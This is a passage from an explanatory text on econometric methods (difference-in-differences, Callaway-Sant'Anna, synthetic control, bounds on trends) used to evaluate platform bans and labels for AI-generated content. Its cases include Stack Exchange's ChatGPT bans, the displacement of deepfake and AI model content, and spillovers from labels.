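Researchers avoid most of these access problems with Stack Exchange because its data files are public. Its volunteer moderators, like Reddit's, write separate rules for each community. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, some communities banned AI-generated answers, on different dates, but most did not. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) used these differences to estimate the effect of a ban in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. They concluded that a ban increases the number of questions but reduces the share that quickly receive a satisfactory answer. The size of the estimated effects, and whether they appear at all, depends on which communities one studies and how one averages over the dates.

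### The communities and the window

By April 2023, 18 of Stack Exchange's nearly 180 communities had announced a ban. Moderators there used detection software and their own judgement to find AI-generated answers, deleted them and suspended some of the people who posted them. Ma and colleagues treated each ban as starting when it was announced. Their data cover the 19 weeks from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023.

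Communities with a ban may have differed from the others beforehand, so the researchers compared communities that had been similarly likely to adopt one. They estimated this likelihood using data from 1 November to 5 December 2022, before the first ban, on eight characteristics of each community: age, questions per day, answers per question, share of questions with any answer, number of deleted answers, views per post, average answer score, and whether its subject was scientific or technical. This left 15 communities with a ban and 85 without.

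The busiest week of any community in the matched sample had about 525 questions. Stack Overflow was receiving thousands a week, so it cannot be in the sample, and the results do not cover its ban, which is the best known.

Matching on past activity can cause the same problem as selecting the most toxic users in the NetzDG study, because a community chosen for an unusual November may drift back to its usual level. A formal test by Ma and colleagues supported matching on earlier outcomes.

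The researchers also checked whether the bans had reduced AI-generated content. They ran an AI detector on about 230,000 answers and classified an answer as AI-generated if the detector put the likelihood above 90%. By that measure, 3.6% of all answers were AI-generated. The share was similar in both groups of communities before the bans. Afterwards it fell sharply in communities with a ban and rose slightly in the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. As with any detector, some of the fall could still come from people who learned to disguise AI-generated answers.

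### Three outcomes and one regression

Ma and colleagues measured three outcomes for each community in each week: the number of questions, the average number of answers per question, and the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours. On Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted, which signals that it solved the problem. More than 70% of questions that get an accepted answer get it within eight hours.

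For the first two outcomes, they added one before taking the logarithm, so that a week without questions still had a value. A small change in a logarithm is roughly a percentage change, so a community that goes from 3 questions a week to 4 counts as much as one that goes from 300 to 375. Most communities in the sample were small, typically with about 15 questions a week.

The regression is

Y_it = β₀ + β₁ Ban_it + x_i + θ_t + ε_it

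| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y_it | The outcome in community i in week t |
| Ban_it | 1 if community i has a ban in week t, otherwise 0 |
| β₁ | The estimated effect of a ban |
| β₀ | A constant, the average level without a ban |
| x_i | The community fixed effect, a permanent difference between community i and the others |
| θ_t | The week fixed effect, a change in week t that all communities share |
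| ε_it | Whatever is left over |

The community fixed effects prevent a large community from looking like an effect of its ban merely because it is large. The week fixed effects remove shocks common to all communities, such as a quiet Christmas week. With two groups and two periods, β₁ is exactly the subtraction that gave −120 views for platform A, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*

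Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how far chance would typically move it. A community that is busy one week tends to be busy the next, so 19 weeks from one community provide less information than one week from each of 19 communities. Ma and colleagues allowed for this by grouping, or clustering, the errors by community.

For questions, β₁ is 0.130, with a standard error of 0.047. Because the outcome is in logarithms, this is a rise of about 14% (e^0.130 − 1), or roughly two more questions a week in the typical community. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 25%. The number of answers per question barely changed (−0.006, standard error 0.027).

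The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points (standard error 1.5). Ma and colleagues write this as "3.3%", but the average share was only 16.3%, so it fell by about a fifth. The number of quickly solved questions also fell, from 16 out of 100 to about 15 out of 114 at these rates, so the increase in questions does not fully explain the lower share.

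Removing AI-generated answers can hardly explain a drop of that size on its own. Questions in the sample got about one answer each, so a 3.6% share of AI-generated answers means three or four per 100 questions. Askers would have had to accept almost every one of them within eight hours for their removal to cause a 3.3-point drop. Either the detector missed many AI-generated answers, or something else slowed the answers down. Ma and colleagues found that after a ban, questions outside science and technology became longer, more subjective and richer in words about social life, and more experienced users asked them. Such questions probably take longer to answer well, which may explain the slowdown.

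### Differences between communities

Ma and colleagues used Stack Exchange's subject categories to separate the 56 scientific and technical (STEM) communities in their sample from the other 44, which cover subjects such as the arts, culture and professional life. Outside STEM, questions rose by 25% (an estimate of 0.224), and the share with a quick accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. In STEM communities, the estimates were 0.060 and −0.7 percentage points, neither distinguishable from zero.

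They next asked whether a ban matters more where AI answers are bad. They sampled up to ten questions from each community, 1,612 in total, and had ChatGPT answer them. Two people with graduate-level training compared its answers with the accepted human ones, looking things up where necessary, and rated their reliability from 1 to 5. The average was about 3.4. The researchers then split the communities at the median rating.

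| | Questions (log) | Quick accepted answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT less reliable | +0.224 | −0.5 |
| ChatGPT more reliable | +0.054 | −5.1 |

A simple explanation fits this pattern. A ban would have attracted more questions where ChatGPT answered poorly, because people could expect a human reply, and slowed answers where it answered well, because people who had been answering with its help lost a fast tool. If so, the two effects occur mostly in different communities, and the "double-edged" result for the average community combines places that gained questions with places that lost speed. The ratings of ChatGPT's answers are rough, since they are based on ten questions per community, and they describe the ChatGPT of early 2023. Ma and colleagues advise caution in applying the findings to later models.

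A third split is less convincing. Ma and colleagues scored how social each community's questions were and report that a ban raises the number of questions in the more social half. The estimate for that half is 0.113, which is statistically significant. The estimate for the less social half is larger, at 0.138, but not significant because its standard error is nearly twice as big. Their own test found no significant difference between the two halves (p = 0.40), so the effect may be the same size in both.

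### Bans that began on different dates

The regression above works well when every treated community adopts its ban at the same time. When adoption is staggered, its estimate can be biased, because it also compares later adopters with communities that already have a ban. Econometricians call these "forbidden comparisons". The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that β₁ is a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons in the data, including these.

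Two hypothetical communities would each get 100 questions a week without a ban. In each, a ban raises the weekly total by 10 for the first four weeks and by 30 after that.

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (ban from week 5) | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Late (ban from week 9) | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Comparing Early with Late between the first two periods gives (110 − 100) − (100 − 100) = +10, which is right. The regression also compares Late with Early between the last two periods:

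(110 − 100) − (130 − 110) = −10

Late gained 10 questions from its ban, but Early gained another 20 over the same weeks. Subtracting Early's gain assumes that Late would have gained 20 questions without its ban, so the comparison gives −10. The regression averages +10 and −10 and gives an effect of zero, although both bans raised the number of questions in every week they were in force. In effect, it gives Early's later gain of 30 a negative weight.

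*Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, explains that the problem disappears if each community's effect stays constant over time. The regression then gives a sensible average even if some communities respond more strongly than others. But they consider constant effects often implausible, and these seem especially implausible for a ban, since users need time to notice it. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) adds that negative weights on early adopters' later effects are common when the data contain few periods before treatment, as the Stack Exchange study's data do.

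Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, proposed a way round the problem, which they applied to American states that had raised their minimum wage in different years. Their estimator never uses a treated group as a comparison. It calculates a separate effect for each group g, the communities that banned AI in week g, and each later week t:

effect(g, t) = change in group g from week g − 1 to week t − the same change in communities with no ban by week t

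The researcher then averages these effects using weights they choose, such as the number of communities in each group. If the example also had a third community that never adopted a ban and stayed at 100 questions, the estimator would give effects of 10 and 30 for Early and 10 for Late, which average 16.7, the true figure. The standard regression on the same three communities would give 10, because it puts no weight on Early's later gain.

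### Results with the Callaway-Sant'Anna estimator

Ma and colleagues reran their analysis with this estimator. The table shows both sets of estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Standard regression | Callaway-Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (log), all communities | 0.130 (0.047) | 0.070 (0.069) |
| – STEM | 0.060 (0.078) | −0.001 (0.099) |
| – other | 0.224 (0.046) | 0.168 (0.081) |
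| Quick accepted answers (share), all communities | −0.033 (0.015) | −0.023 (0.032) |
| – STEM | −0.007 (0.015) | 0.038 (0.028) |
| – other | −0.067 (0.025) | −0.114 (0.050) |

For all communities together, neither effect remains statistically significant. The new interval for questions runs from a fall of 6% to a rise of 23%, which includes both zero and the original 14%. This doesn't refute the first estimate, but the study no longer has firm evidence of an effect across all the communities.

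Forbidden comparisons are probably not the main reason for the change, since 85 of the 100 communities never adopted a ban and provide plenty of clean comparisons. Part of the change may come from the new estimator dropping two communities, both in STEM. It most likely dropped them because their bans began in the first week, leaving no earlier week for comparison. But outside STEM the sample stayed the same, and the estimate for questions still fell by a quarter.

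The choice of baseline is a more likely cause. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method measures every change from the last week before the ban, whereas the standard regression uses all the weeks before the ban. Roth and colleagues explain that an average over many weeks is less noisy, but a single recent week is safer if the groups were slowly drifting apart. In a community with 15 questions a week, one week's count is very noisy, which would help explain the larger standard errors.

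Outside STEM, both effects keep their direction and remain significant, so they are the study's best-supported findings. Their size is much less certain. The interval for the effect on questions runs from 1% to 39%. The estimated fall of 11.4 points in quick accepted answers is more than half of their average share of about 19.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that flagged only 3.6% of answers.

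The study provides only limited evidence that the bans had no effect in STEM communities. The interval for questions there runs from an 18% fall to a 21% rise, so it does not rule out an effect as large as the one found elsewhere. For questions, the estimated difference between the two groups of communities is only 1.3 standard errors from zero under the new method. For quick answers it is 2.7, so the bans' effect on those does differ between the groups, unless something else caused the difference.

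The 14% figure is therefore not a general estimate of the effect of bans. According to Ma and colleagues, *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Wang and Zheng, 2024) studied bans on the same network, using a sample dominated by Stack Overflow, and found that both questions and answers declined.

### The weeks before the bans

Ma and colleagues checked for parallel trends with an event study. They replaced the single ban variable with a separate variable for each week before and after a ban, and set the estimate for the last week before the ban to zero. If the groups had been moving together, the estimates for earlier weeks should be near zero, and a break should appear only once the ban begins. Plotted by week, the estimates also show how the effect changes over time.

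The differences were not significant in the weeks just before the bans, but some differences in the number of questions were significant more than eight weeks before. The researchers give these little weight because a typical community had only about five weeks of data before its ban, so only communities that adopted bans late contribute to the earliest estimates.

The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Roth and colleagues point out that such tests often have too little power to detect a drift large enough to matter, and that publishing only studies that pass them can distort the published results. If the plot comes from the standard regression and effects differ between early and late adopters, the estimates for the weeks before the bans can also include effects from after them, which can create a false trend or hide a real one.

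A typical community's ban came five weeks after 30 November, in early January, so its "before" period was December and the holidays. The week fixed effects remove the Christmas lull only if it was equally deep in every community. If the communities with a ban had more students among their users, they would have lost more questions in December and regained more in January, and the estimated effect of the ban would include that recovery.

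Starting the window earlier would have helped with the holidays, but it would also have mixed the effect of the bans with that of ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November and drew questions away from some subjects more than others. Ma and colleagues argue that AI-generated answers and complaints about them were already frequent in the month before ChatGPT. They also repeated the analysis using only communities with at least a month of data before their ban, and got similar results.

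The paper also reports a placebo test, which applies the same method to bans that did not happen. It found no significant effect on any of the three outcomes, but this is evidence only against large errors. If the placebo estimate was about as precise as the main one, it would have needed to exceed 0.09 to count as significant, so a false effect two-thirds as large as the reported 0.130 could have gone undetected. A particularly useful placebo would move the real ban dates to the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed. Any rise in January 2022 would directly measure the seasonal error, and Stack Exchange's public files go back far enough to run this test.

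### Communities that chose their own bans

Moderators did not choose their policies at random. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reports that the site's moderators acted to slow a rise in ChatGPT answers, which they considered mostly wrong. If other communities also acted during a surge, some of the later return to normal might have happened without a ban, as with X's wartime rule. The Callaway-Sant'Anna estimator is especially vulnerable to this bias because it uses the last week before the ban as its baseline.

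Other bans depended more on individual moderators. On Server Fault, Stack Exchange's site for system administrators, one moderator posted the policy *ChatGPT answers not permitted* before users or the other moderators had discussed it. The moderator expected the policy to change and doubted that they had much time to investigate suspected AI posts. A ban that depends on one person's initiative is closer to a random event, which helps the comparison. But a ban announced quickly, with little time for enforcement, is a weak version of the treatment, and a study that measures effects from the announcement date treats it like any other ban.

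In January 2023, a staff member noted that opinions about AI varied from site to site and changed over time, on the page *Is there a list of ChatGPT or other AI-related discussions and policies* on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself. *UQ* (2025), a test of language models on unanswered questions, lists the sites' later policies, which don't follow an obvious rule. Mathematics and Science Fiction & Fantasy forbid AI-generated content, while Physics, History and Puzzling allow it if the poster references it properly.

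Communities without an official ban may also have deleted AI-generated answers under their ordinary quality rules. The two groups would then differ less in practice than in policy, and the estimated effect would be too small.

Ma and colleagues addressed the selection problem in several ways. They compared the matched groups on the share of AI-generated answers, the number of discussions about AI and the reputation of the people posting AI answers, and found no remaining differences. They allowed for the possibility that moderators copied bans they had seen elsewhere on the network. They also used communities that banned AI later as the comparison group for those that banned it earlier, reasoning that both were willing to ban it. The results held, but the last check cannot rule out bias from whatever led one community to act in December and another in March, and a sudden surge of AI-generated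 answers is an obvious candidate.

### Fifteen bans, or one

The usual formula for clustered standard errors assumes many treated and many untreated groups. Roth and colleagues warn that it can perform poorly when only a few groups are treated. The Stack Exchange study has 15 communities with a ban, and fewer outside STEM, where it reports its main findings. Its standard errors may therefore be too small.

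A permutation test is one remedy. The researcher assigns imaginary bans to 15 of the 100 communities at random, runs the regression, and repeats this a thousand times. If the imaginary bans often produce an estimate as large as the real one, chance is a good explanation for the real estimate. The test needs no formula for the standard error, but it treats every community as equally likely to have adopted a ban, even though the communities chose whether to adopt one.

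When only one platform adopts a rule, the number of platforms compared limits how small the permutation test's p-value can be. If one platform of 20 adopts a label, there are only 20 ways to assign it, so the p-value can't fall below 1/20, or 5%, even if that platform shows the largest change. With only two platforms, it can't fall below one half.

*Unraveling the Impact* is a study of this last kind. Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan compared Stack Overflow, which banned ChatGPT, with Reddit, which had no such site-wide ban, and looked at the language of posts and the votes they received. Data from two huge platforms give a study millions of posts, but they do not add platforms. Suppose that each platform's average views shift by about 5% between two periods for reasons of its own, such as a redesign or a big news story. The difference between the two shifts will then typically be

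√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7%

even if neither platform changes a rule. The invented platform A's 12% fall in views would be only 1.7 times this ordinary difference. A regression that treated every post as independent could put the standard error at a tenth of a percent and make the same 12% look certain. In a comparison between Instagram and TikTok, most of the uncertainty comes from what else happened to Instagram and TikTok, and no number of posts reduces it.

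### Synthetic control

When only one platform adopts a rule, a researcher can use synthetic control to compare it with a weighted average of several other platforms instead of a single, possibly poorly chosen one. The method chooses nonnegative weights that sum to one so that the average follows the platform with the rule as closely as possible before the rule takes effect. Afterward, the same weighted average estimates what would have happened without the rule.

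In the earlier example, platform A starts labelling AI-generated posts after month 3. We now add C, a second platform without labels. The figures are average views per post.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (labels from month 4) | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 | 850 |
| B | 900 | 920 | 900 | 870 |
| C | 1,100 | 1,040 | 1,100 | 990 |
| Half B, half C | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 | 930 |

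The half-and-half mixture matches A in all three earlier months and falls to 930 views in month 4, so the estimated effect of the labels is 850 − 930 = −80 views. Difference-in-differences with B alone again gives −120, but B is a poor comparison because it rose in month 2 while A fell.

The match is persuasive only if it covers many months, because with three months and thirty comparison platforms, some weighted average of those platforms will fit by luck. If YouTube has more views per video than every comparison platform, no weighted average can match its level, and the researcher has to compare growth since a starting month instead.

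To judge whether −80 is large, researchers pretend that each comparison platform adopted the rule, build a mixture for it from the others, and count how often the resulting gap is at least as large. With twenty platforms, the p-value again cannot be lower than 1/20. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) covers cases where the treated platform may grow at a different rate from the mixture. It assumes the two drift apart steadily by no more than a set amount, and widens the confidence interval to cover the worst drift within that limit.

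The method also needs comparison platforms that have no AI rule, and these are becoming scarce. Stack Exchange had such sites for about a year. In its *February 22, 2024 Update* (2024), the company said that a notice telling people to cite the sources of their answers, part of its guidance on AI-generated content, would become the default on all its sites within weeks. Studies of later bans on the network can therefore compare a ban with a citation rule, but not with having no AI rule.

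### Putting bounds on unequal trends

Researchers can also stop assuming that the trends were parallel and ask how unequal they would have to be to overturn the result. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth worked out how to do this using the differences visible before the rule. In their leading version, as *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) summarises it,

difference in trends after the rule ≤ M × largest difference in trends before it

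The researcher picks M. Setting it to 0 restores parallel trends, and 1 allows a departure as large as the worst one already seen. Suppose that before the labels, the gap between A and B never moved by more than 40 views from one month to the next. The estimate of −120 then becomes a range:

| M | Possible effect of the labels (views per post) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −120 |
| 1 | −160 to −80 |
| 2 | −200 to −40 |
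| 3 | −240 to 0 |

The finding that labels reduce views holds until the departure is three times the worst one on record. In real data, sampling error widens every range, so the result would fail at a smaller departure. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026), a study of hospital patients, reports this kind of check in the usual way, with confidence intervals at M = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The reader looks for the first interval that includes zero.

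Another version suits groups that were already drifting apart steadily. It extends the earlier drift in a straight line and lets the true drift deviate from that line by a limited amount, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains. If A had been losing 20 views a month relative to B before the labels, extending the line would change the estimate after one month from −120 to −100.

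Both versions use the earlier periods to set how large a difference to allow for, so they are less reliable when the history is short. With only three earlier months, the largest difference may be small by luck. In small communities it is likely to be too large, because random swings in a handful of weekly questions can inflate it and make the bounds too wide to be useful. *Beyond Pretrends* shows that the researcher can use the average earlier difference instead of the largest, which makes the answer depend less on one odd week.

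Ma and colleagues do not list such bounds among their robustness checks, but rough ones can be calculated from their published figures for the rise in questions outside STEM. The standard regression gives an estimate of 0.224 with a standard error of 0.046, so the difference in trends would have to reach about 14% before the interval included zero. The Callaway-Sant'Anna estimate is 0.168 with a standard error of 0.081, so a difference of 1% to 3% would be enough, depending on how the interval is built. An uneven recovery from the Christmas holidays could easily cause a difference of that size.

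## When users and content move between platforms

The estimates so far mostly treat the comparison platform as unaffected by the rule, but the same people often use both platforms. Someone whose AI-generated images break a new ban on one site can upload them to another. Artists who dislike AI-generated work also move. In March 2023, artists angry at Lofter's image generator could go to Graffiti Kingdom, which had just banned AI-generated images, and some of Lofter's artists already posted on other sites. These spillovers can badly bias an estimate.

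### The same ban, measured three ways

Suppose platform A bans AI-generated posts and that this removes 100 of them a week. People repost 40 of those on platform B, which has no ban.

| AI-generated posts per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A (ban) | 500 | 400 | −100 |
| Platform B (no ban) | 300 | 340 | +40 |
| A minus B | 200 | 60 | **−140** |
| A plus B | 800 | 740 | **−60** |

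Difference-in-differences gives −140, but that measures only how much the gap between the two platforms changed, which few people want to know. A's managers need −100, the ban's effect on their own site. A regulator who wants to know how much less AI-generated content people post anywhere needs −60.

If E is the number of posts that leave A and r is the share of them that reappear on B, then

difference-in-differences = −E × (1 + r)

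net change = −E × (1 − r)

If a researcher knows only the −140 and that r lies between 0 and 1, the effect on A is somewhere between −70 and −140 and the net change is between 0 and −140. Knowing that r is between 0.2 and 0.5 would narrow the effect on A to between −93 and −117, but the net change could still be anything from −47 to −93. Posts that reappear on a third platform would make the true net change smaller still.

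The bias can also run the other way, because some creators post the same video on every platform. If they earn their money on A, a ban there may lead them to stop making the videos, and B would lose posts too. If A loses 100 posts and B loses 30, difference-in-differences gives −100 − (−30) = −70, which understates the effect on A. The net change across both platforms is −130.

Displacement can distort estimates more when changes are measured in percentages. If B started with only 100 AI-generated posts a week, the extra 40 would be a 40% rise. A regression on logarithms, like the one Ma and colleagues used for Stack Exchange, would divide A's 0.8 by B's 1.4 and give an estimated fall of 43%, although A's true fall is 20%. Small rivals with loose rules are the worst comparison groups because displaced content is most likely to go there and cause a large percentage rise.

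### Two Reddit communities that built their own sites

Researchers first measured this kind of movement in cases unrelated to AI. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues followed two Reddit communities whose leaders set up standalone websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting. The researchers compared 120 days of posts on Reddit before each sanction with 120 days on the new site afterwards. They fitted a straight line to each period and measured the jump between the lines, leaving out the 15 days on either side.

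Daily posts fell 55% for the Trump forum and 73% for the other. In terms of the example, about 45 and 27 of every 100 posts reappeared. The net reductions were probably smaller, because the researchers tracked only one destination for each community and some members may have gone elsewhere.

Daily posts per active user rose by 31% and 123% in the two communities after the move, because casual members had dropped out. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people in the Trump community and 286 in the other who used the same username on both sites. These people had always posted heavily, and they typically posted about 43% and 31% less afterwards.

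Counting posts misses changes in what people write. Among the matched Trump supporters who had written toxic posts both before and after the move, the share of posts that Google's Perspective software rated as toxic rose by about a third. The other community showed no significant change. If the rise applied to everyone who moved, the total number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about 40%, because people wrote 45% as many posts as before.

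Many people who join a new platform also stay on the old one, so the new platform can affect the old one. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022), in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, studied the same two communities and a third. They compared 1,478 people who posted both on Reddit and on the new sites with similar former members who posted only on Reddit. After the sanctions both groups became more toxic on Reddit, but the toxicity of those who used both sites rose by 20% to 41% more. Because both groups had lost their forum, the comparison estimates the effect of joining the new site, not of the sanction. Matching on past behaviour cannot fully account for why some people chose to join.

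People are probably more likely to move after a ban if they cared more about what they lost. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) reached this conclusion from two Reddit bans that sent users to a rival called Voat. A hobbyist who tries an image generator once may stop after a ban, while someone who sells AI-generated pictures has a reason to find another site.

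### After MrDeepFakes closed

The best-measured AI case concerns sexual deepfakes, AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. A week later MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed. Its operators wrote on the homepage that a "critical service provider" had cut them off, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

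Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened on three other sites. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board, and they left the other two unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. For each site, they compared the sections where people shared or requested deepfakes with a synthetic control built from the site's other adult sections, over the 23 weeks after the vote.

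| Section | Change in posts per week | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" tag | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "Fakes" tag | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" tag | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, requests board | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

These figures are good evidence that the vote and the closure together did not reduce deepfake activity on the three sites. The 4chan result is the weakest because only ten sections were available for the placebo tests and the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April. The board was at least a good proxy for demand, since 86% of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers sampled asked for a sexual deepfake.

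The evidence that MrDeepFakes users moved there is much weaker. Posting on Site A rose above its synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Site A alone also gained 737 posts a week, while MrDeepFakes had averaged roughly 134 a week over seven years (about 48,700 in total). MrDeepFakes was probably busier in its last months, and a post may not mean the same thing on both sites, but its former users are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

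Better and cheaper image tools may also explain the rise. A synthetic control built from sections that do not feature AI cannot remove growth specific to AI, unless that growth had already appeared before April. Some of the rise on Site B may come from uploaders choosing the tag "AI-generated" where they once chose "Celebrities", which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge they can't rule out. The Act could also affect the other adult sections, because it covers real images published without consent. If it deterred people from posting those, the synthetic control would fall and the estimated rise would be too large.

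In terms of the earlier example, the researchers measured the gain on B but not the loss on A, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the total rose or fell. Outside the three sites, interest in making such images held steady. Ten leading "nudifier" sites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*.

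### When people copy files before a ban

Civitai is a site for sharing AI models, which people download to generate images in a particular style or of a particular person. In May 2025 it announced a ban on models of real people, citing payment processors and new laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models before Civitai deleted them, and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

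Before the ban, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had counted 33,804 add-on models of real people on Civitai, so the rescued models equal about 15% of that number. The share that survived could be higher, because nobody can count the copies on people's own computers.

Models banned from Civitai moved to Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face had a strict written rule against them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that before Civitai's ban, Hugging Face explicitly prohibited models of identifiable people without their consent, while Civitai did not. But Hugging Face seemed to act mainly on complaints. A researcher who chose Hugging Face as a comparison platform because its rule was strict and had not changed would have chosen the platform that received the banned models.

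An earlier change at Civitai, which tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, had a more visible effect. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, tracked models advertised for uses that the main sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. They found that 79% of the models of this kind that appeared that month on CivArchive, a site that indexes copies of models from elsewhere, arrived on 24 April, the day after the change. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Wang and colleagues describe a migration, but the steady uploads to Civitai suggest that people were backing up models rather than leaving. They collected their data up to May 2026, so the Civitai counts probably omit models that the site had deleted by then.

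Copying produces a different error from moving. Suppose A hosts 100 models and announces a ban, and users copy all 100 to B before A deletes any. Difference-in-differences gives 0 − 100 = −100, although A has lost nothing. Once A deletes them, the estimate becomes −200, although the effect on A is −100 and every model is still available on B. Wang and colleagues found 997 models on CivArchive that Civitai had removed but that were still publicly accessible.

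### Ways to reduce the bias

Researchers can follow people from one platform to another, usually by username. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) traced 454 accounts that Twitter had suspended to Gettr, a rival, and found them five times as active there as a matched group. But people who keep their usernames may be unusual. In the Reddit study, they made up only about 20% and 13% of the new sites' users. Someone who wants to pass off AI-generated work as handmade has a good reason to pick a new name, and 4chan has no names to follow. Researchers can't rely on counting how often people talk about leaving instead, because *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that such talk and activity at the destination can diverge.

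Another remedy is a comparison platform that shares few users with A. If only 2 of the 100 lost posts reappear on platform C, comparing A with C gives −102, close to the true effect. However, a platform with a different audience is more likely to follow a different trend, which would violate the parallel trends assumption. It is better to use both B and C, because comparing them also gives an estimate of how much content moved to B, in this case 40 − 2 = +38.

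Researchers can estimate the net change by adding A and B together and comparing the total with C. The total falls by 60, or by 62 relative to C. Posts that people had always put on both platforms count twice unless researchers remove the duplicates first. It is also hard to know which platforms to include and how long to track them.

The harassment forum Kiwi Farms shows how a study's result can depend on the period it covers. Several companies cut off the forum's internet services from August 2022, and its users shifted to Telegram. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that at times that autumn the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum had before. Users returned to the forum when it became available again. A study of the forum alone would have found a steep fall in messages, while one that included Telegram but stopped in November could have found a rise.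 Voluntary moves can also reverse. Many academics who left Twitter for Mastodon after Elon Musk bought it went back, according to research reviewed in *Reddit Rehab* (2025).

Where a rule applies in only one country, language can help separate the people it affects from a comparison group. India's labelling rules, for instance, should affect posts in Hindi far more than posts in Indonesian, and few people read both. Location is less reliable for this when people want to get round a rule. Site B's administrators said they would comply with Britain's age checks but encouraged users to connect through a VPN, which hides their location. British users who did so would appear in the data as foreigners, so the comparison group would include people the rule covers.

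### Unlabelled posts on a platform that labels

A labeling rule can also affect how viewers judge unlabeled posts on the same platform. If some AI-generated images carry a label, viewers may assume that unlabeled images are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw 12 mock posts, six with real news photographs and six with images generated or altered by AI, and rated whether the event shown had happened. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label.

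On a scale from 0 to 1, people who saw labels rated the unlabelled images 0.019 higher than the control group did. Labels lowered ratings of the labelled images by about 0.09, so the spillover was about a fifth of the direct effect. In earlier experiments with fact-check labels on headlines, it was about a third.

The spillover was clearer for the real photographs (+0.024) than for the unlabelled AI images (+0.011, which is not distinguishable from zero), though the experiment was too small to show that the two differ. Believing a real photograph more is arguably a benefit, so the smaller figure matters more for deception. If it is right, labels could backfire on a platform that misses most AI images. The average AI image becomes less believable only if

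labelled share × 0.09 > unlabelled share × 0.011

which requires the platform to label at least 11% of them. Instagram labelled 14% of Indicator's test posts in March 2026, so by this estimate its labels would have done almost nothing, on average, to make AI images less convincing. At the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes, the spillover would cancel about a quarter of the benefit. The experiment may overstate the problem, because a quarter of the posts that participants saw had labels, and people scrolling a real feed probably see far fewer.

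The spillover also affects any study that uses unlabelled posts on the same platform as its comparison group. Pawelczyk and colleagues' estimate of the direct effect has a mild form of this problem, because about half of the unlabelled AI ratings in their comparison came from people who had been shown labels on other images. If those ratings were 0.011 too high, the direct effect is overstated by about 0.005, too little to change their conclusion. On a real platform everyone can see the labels, so all the unlabelled posts may be affected, and researchers need data from users the labels have not reached to measure by how much.

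## How creators responded to bans and to platforms' own AI tools

Two Chinese art sites, Graffiti Kingdom and Lofter, are the closest researchers have to a matched pair of policies. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art on 22 February 2023, and Lofter launched an AI image generator 12 days later, on 6 March. Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, found that creators then uploaded more on Graffiti Kingdom and less on Lofter. The fall on Lofter was large and lasted at least six months, while the rise on Graffiti Kingdom was much smaller and may have lasted only two.

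### Comparing creators at the same age

Each policy reached every creator on the site on the same day, so neither site had unaffected users to compare with. Huang and colleagues instead used a method from a study of how people reacted to a data breach. They grouped creators by the month of their first upload and compared newer groups with older ones at the same number of months after joining.

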